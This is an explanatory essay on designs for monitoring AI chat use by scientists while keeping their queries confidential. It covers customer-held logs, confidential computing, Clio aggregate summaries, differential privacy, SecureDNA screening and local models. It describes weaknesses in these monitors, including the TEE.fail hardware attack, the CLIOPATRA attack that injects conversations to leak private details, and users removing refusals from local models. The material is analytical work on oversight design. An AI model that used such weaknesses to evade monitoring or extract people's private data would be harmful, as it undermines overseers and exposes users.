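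A lawsuit against the provider is a harder case. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed whether a court could order the disclosure of customer-held logs in such a suit. US courts can order a party to produce documents it possesses or has under its "control". A newspaper suing OpenAI might argue that software able to read the logs gives the company control of them. OpenAI could answer that the customer can withdraw the key at any time.

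A more basic criticism in the same comparison is that a promise to keep the text from a company's employees doesn't cover the company's systems. In both designs, the provider's software has to decrypt the text to analyse it. As of August, neither company had explained how its software would do this or published an independent audit.

### Confidential computing

Whoever runs a computer can ordinarily read any text that a program on it has decrypted. Confidential computing uses a processor that keeps a program's memory encrypted while the program runs, so even the machine's administrator sees only scrambled data.

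Before the user sends anything, her software checks which program will process her text, a step called remote attestation. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program, a number that changes if anyone alters a single character of the code, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. If the fingerprint matches that of a version independent experts have inspected, her software releases the key that decrypts her text.

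A safety program running this way could read a month of the virologist's questions and output only a category and a severity. With ten categories and four levels of severity, each alert would take one of 40 values, which is about 5.3 bits. A 5,000-word manuscript contains at least 30,000 bits even after heavy compression, so a program designed to leak one would need more than 5,000 alerts to do it.

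Badly chosen categories could still reveal a lot. A label such as "biology" reveals little, but a provider that added the category "singularities in fluid equations" would learn from a single alert that a customer was working on that problem. An auditor therefore needs to inspect the list of categories as well as the code.

OpenAI is exploring this approach. Tetali, who leads the company's Private Stack team, says in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation offer stronger guarantees than policy alone. Tetali also lists unsolved difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Each update changes the program's fingerprint, so someone has to inspect the program again before users can trust it. If a scientist appeals, nobody can look at what triggered the alert unless she supplies it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic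 mentioned confidential computing when announcing its monitoring system.

In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the hardware that confidential computing relies on. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they attached a device to a server's memory and recovered secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems. An attacker with such keys can forge the proof that a trustworthy program is running. The attack requires physical access to the server, which rules out most hackers but not the company that owns the data centre. Confidential computing therefore protects better against a curious employee or an intruder than against a provider that is determined to cheat.

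### Summaries of many conversations

A provider can also limit what its staff see by showing them groups of conversations instead of individual ones. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in December 2024. A model briefly summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and a description. Clio then discards groups with too few users, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reproduced the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

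Clio helped expose a network of accounts that were using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked abusive. It also helped show that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged ordinary programming questions about network security as hacking attempts, and had wrongly flagged combat statistics for *Dungeons & Dragons*. The same method could reveal that a classifier was flagging most questions about influenza host range, without anyone reading a virologist's questions.

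Clio is poorly suited to finding one person who is trying to build a weapon, because the rule that discards small groups of conversations, which protects a lone scientist's idea, also hides a lone attacker. A provider using Clio also still has a full query log unless it summarizes conversations as they happen and deletes the originals.

In 2026 Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz showed that such summaries can leak private information. Their attack, CLIOPATRA, adds invented conversations that resemble the target's, so that Clio groups them together and includes the target's details in the group's summary. In tests on artificial medical chats, an attacker who knew a person's basic demographics and one symptom recovered the person's medical history in 39% of cases. A rival could try the same attack on a scientist's conversations about an unusual enzyme. The attacker has to see the resulting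 summaries, which normally only Anthropic's staff can do, but a provider that published detailed summaries or shared them with outside researchers could make the attack possible.

### Twelve people working on one problem

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee where Clio relies on a series of sensible precautions. The provider adds random noise to a statistic before anyone sees it. The method satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for any two sets of data that differ in one person's records, and for any result,

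probability of the result with her data ≤ *e*^ε × probability of the result without it

and the same holds with the two sets exchanged. Here *e* is about 2.718. With ε = 1, one person's data can therefore change the odds of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7. Suppose a rival thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the chemist is working on a certain catalyst. After seeing the published statistic, the rival could raise that to about one in 370 at most.

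The guarantee weakens for groups. Removing 12 people's data takes 12 steps, and each step can change the odds by a factor of up to *e*, so all 12 together can change them by a factor of up to *e*¹², or about 163,000. A rival who starts out thinking there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this group exists could end up more than 99% sure.

For example, suppose a provider reports how many users asked about singularities in fluid equations in a given week, and adds noise from a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak) scaled so that ε = 1. The noise is larger than 3 in either direction only about 5% of the time, so the reported number will usually be between 9 and 15 if 12 people asked, and between −3 and 3 if nobody did. Anyone reading the report can tell these two cases apart, though they can't tell whether a particular mathematician was among the 12.

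A scientist in a small field may need to keep the direction of the whole group's research secret. The provider could protect all 12 people by choosing ε = 1/12, which limits the whole group's effect to a factor of 2.7. This raises the typical noise from about 1.4 people to about 17, which is enough to hide a count of 12 but hardly affects a count of 10,000 biologists. The provider can therefore still publish useful figures about biology, but it has to decide in advance how large a group to conceal.

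Repeated reports weaken the protection. If the provider publishes the count every week for a year with fresh noise each time, and the same people keep asking, a reader can average the 52 reports. Averaging cuts the typical error from 1.4 to about 0.2, which is small enough to show whether 11 or 12 people were asking. The protection also depends on what the provider treats as one person's data. If the provider protects each question separately, a chemist who asked 200 questions gets only as much protection as a group of 200 people would.

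Howarth worried in *Science* that a provider might learn where researchers were close to a breakthrough. Differential privacy with ε = 1 would not prevent this in a field of 12 researchers. A provider would do better to report only broad subjects, wait several months before releasing figures, and keep even the aggregate data from its own research staff. These precautions hardly weaken misuse monitoring, because an attempt to build a weapon would not show up in a noisy count anyway.

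### Cryptographic screening

DNA companies can check an order for dangerous sequences without showing it to the organisation that keeps the list of them. SecureDNA, a free screening system, was designed to keep both the order and the list secret, because customers don't want to reveal their sequences and biosecurity specialists don't want to publish the most dangerous ones.

The DNA company's software cuts an order into overlapping pieces of 30 letters, so a sequence of 1,000 letters gives 971 pieces. It converts each piece into a number *x* and checks it as follows:

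1. It picks a secret random number *r* and sends *x*^*r* to a set of key servers, which can't recover *x* from it.
2. The servers apply a secret key *k* and return *x*^*rk*. The key is split among them, so no server has all of it.
3. The software removes *r*, which leaves *x*^*k*, and sends this to a database.
4. The database contains *h*^*k* for every dangerous piece *h*. It finds a match only if *x* and *h* are the same.

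The calculation uses a kind of multiplication that is easy to do but infeasible to reverse. The database's operator learns whether a piece matched, but nothing useful about the pieces that did not. A laboratory with permission to work on a listed pathogen can attach a certificate to its order, so a match need not delay legitimate work. SecureDNA's developers have tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA ordered from companies in the United States, Europe and China.

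In 2025 a team led by Alan Sherman, at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, reported that servers in the SecureDNA system did not properly verify who was contacting them. An attacker who controlled one of the servers could have got round the limits on the number of queries and worked out parts of the list of dangers. This threatened the list more than it threatened customers' orders. SecureDNA fixed the flaw in a later version.

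Screening of this kind would suit some biological AI tools, because their output is also a sequence. A host could check every protein that a design tool produced without keeping any of them. The screening would miss dangerous designs that resemble nothing on the list, and AI tools are good at producing new sequences for known functions. It would be no use for a chatbot, because the virologist could ask about host range in thousands of ways and no list could contain them all.

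### Running the model locally

When a scientist runs an open-weight model on her own machine, no provider stores her text, trains on it, flags it or receives a court order for it. She decides whether to keep a log, which she can use as evidence of when she had an idea.

Some of the drawbacks of running a model locally are practical. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 gigabytes of memory even at four bits per parameter, which is more than most laptops have. The scientist also has to install updates and secure the machine herself, and others can still obtain whatever she saves through a warrant or a lawsuit. If her local agent searches the web or calls a hosted tool, some of her text will still go to outside servers.

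Running a model locally also removes provider monitoring entirely. The remaining checks are any refusals the user has not removed, laboratory access rules and the screening of DNA orders. Losing provider monitoring hardly matters when the user is a mathematician, but it matters much more when the model could guide a novice through growing a virus. The confidentiality case for local use is therefore strongest in fields where misuse would do little harm.

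A university could run an open-weight model on its own servers for everyone. This would cost less per person and wouldn't be limited by what a laptop can run, but the university would become the provider and would have to decide what to log.

### The designs compared

| Design | Who holds the text | Who holds the keys | Who sees a flag | What gets out | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
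| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | The customer, who lets the monitoring software decrypt | The customer's security team | An alert without text; the team's report to Anthropic | A dishonest customer; patterns longer than the window or, probably, across customers |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer, though OpenAI may have access under legal orders | The customer in full; OpenAI in outline | Category and severity | Probably patterns across customers; context that a label can't convey |
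| Confidential computing | The provider, in protected memory | The approved program | Whoever the program is designed to tell | Whatever the program is designed to output | Whatever its classifier misses |
| Aggregate summaries | The provider | The provider | Provider staff, for groups only | Topics and counts | A lone attacker |
| Cryptographic screening | The user or the DNA company | Several servers, each with a part | The DNA company and the database | Whether a piece matches | Anything not on the list |
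| Local open-weight model | The scientist | The scientist | Nobody | Nothing, unless the model calls outside services | Everything |

A provider can combine several of these designs. For example, it could run the monitoring software for customer-held logs inside protected memory, which would partly address the complaint that the provider's systems can still read the text.

### When the customer is the wrongdoer

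EFS sends its alerts to the customer, who may be the one misusing the model. If the operator of the chikungunya platform that Anthropic banned had held its own logs, the operator would have received the alerts, despite having the most to lose from them.

Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing who is eligible. A front company would have to pass the eligibility check before it received any alerts, and classifiers would still block individual requests. PSP handles the problem better, since OpenAI learns of every alert and can act if a customer keeps ignoring serious ones. Anthropic could do something similar under EFS, without revealing any text, by counting each customer's unanswered Safety Cases.

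A dishonest insider at an honest institution is harder to deal with. A security team that knows no virology will ask the in-house expert whether a flagged conversation looks normal, and the expert may be the person who wrote it. In a similar case, Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI later held responsible for the anthrax letters, helped to analyse anthrax from them early in the investigation.

For the most serious categories, an independent reviewer could receive the alert at the same time as the customer. The reviewer might be a biosafety specialist who works for neither the customer nor the provider and has a duty of confidentiality like a referee's. The reviewer and the provider could each hold half of a spare decryption key. Neither could open the text alone, but together they could open it without the customer's agreement. The customer would lose full custody in rare cases, and some of the banks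 that helped design EFS would probably refuse this arrangement. A university might accept it more readily than letting the provider's staff decide.

### Laboratories with nobody to review

Suppose a university has 3,000 researchers who each have 1,000 exchanges a year with an AI tool, and the monitoring system opens one case per 20,000 exchanges. That would be 150 cases a year. At two hours each, they would take 300 hours, or about eight weeks of one person's time. The rates are invented, but a large university could manage that much work.

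An independent laboratory of eight people would have one case to review every two and a half years. It would have time for the review but nobody suitable to do it, because the head of the laboratory would be either the person flagged or that person's supervisor. The laboratory would also need cloud storage, encryption keys and someone who knows how to manage both. Gogia observes in CBINEWS that zero retention moves the burden of investigation instead of removing it, which applies most strongly to a group this small.

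Small laboratories could share a reviewer. In the example, 375 laboratories of eight people would produce 150 cases in total, as many as the university. A scientific society or a regional biosafety office could employ one part-time specialist for all of them. The specialist would see far more cases than any laboratory head and get better at recognising false positives.

### When the employer reads the flags

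Customer-held logs protect a scientist from the provider by giving the record of her queries to her employer, who decides whether to renew her contract and may sponsor her visa. Companies already want more oversight of this kind. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list a security centre and other new controls for Claude Enterprise administrators, introduced on 5 November to give security teams more visibility.

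Under the earlier decision rule, a more accurate reviewer could deter the virologist more. When the provider reviewed flags, she expected asking her question to cost $53.80 and bring a benefit of $100. Suppose the university takes over reviewing flags. It knows about her biosafety approval, so the chance that a flag makes her lose her account falls from 9% to 1%. But the security team sits near the grants office, so she puts the chance of losing her $500,000 grant at 2% instead of 1%.

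- Cost of a flag: 0.01 × $2,000 + 0.02 × $500,000 = $10,020
- Expected cost of asking: 0.01 × $10,020 + $2 for a possible leak = $102.20

A scientist may stop asking an AI tool questions even if the university makes far fewer mistakes about her account. The university's reviewers would have to be separate from anyone who influences scientists' careers, so a biosafety officer is a better choice than a head of department. The university could also forbid using the logs in decisions about promotion or discipline unless a reviewer had confirmed serious misuse.

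Keeping text for seven days instead of 30 would also help, because a curious manager or a thief would find about a quarter as much. But the university would miss patterns that took longer than a week to emerge, and a tip from outside might arrive after the text had been deleted. A university could compromise by keeping dates and risk scores for the full month but the text for only a week, as long as it deleted the scores of anyone it had cleared.

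Scientists also need evidence that people open their queries only when the rules allow, whoever holds the text. Under an earlier version of its 30-day rule, Anthropic offered eligible organisations logs that recorded access to their data. Such logs deter snooping only if someone independent reads them. An outside auditor could compare the number of conversations opened with the number of cases, ask why a random sample was opened, and publish the totals. The auditor could do this without reading the queries, and could still discover that the virologist's head of department had read hers.
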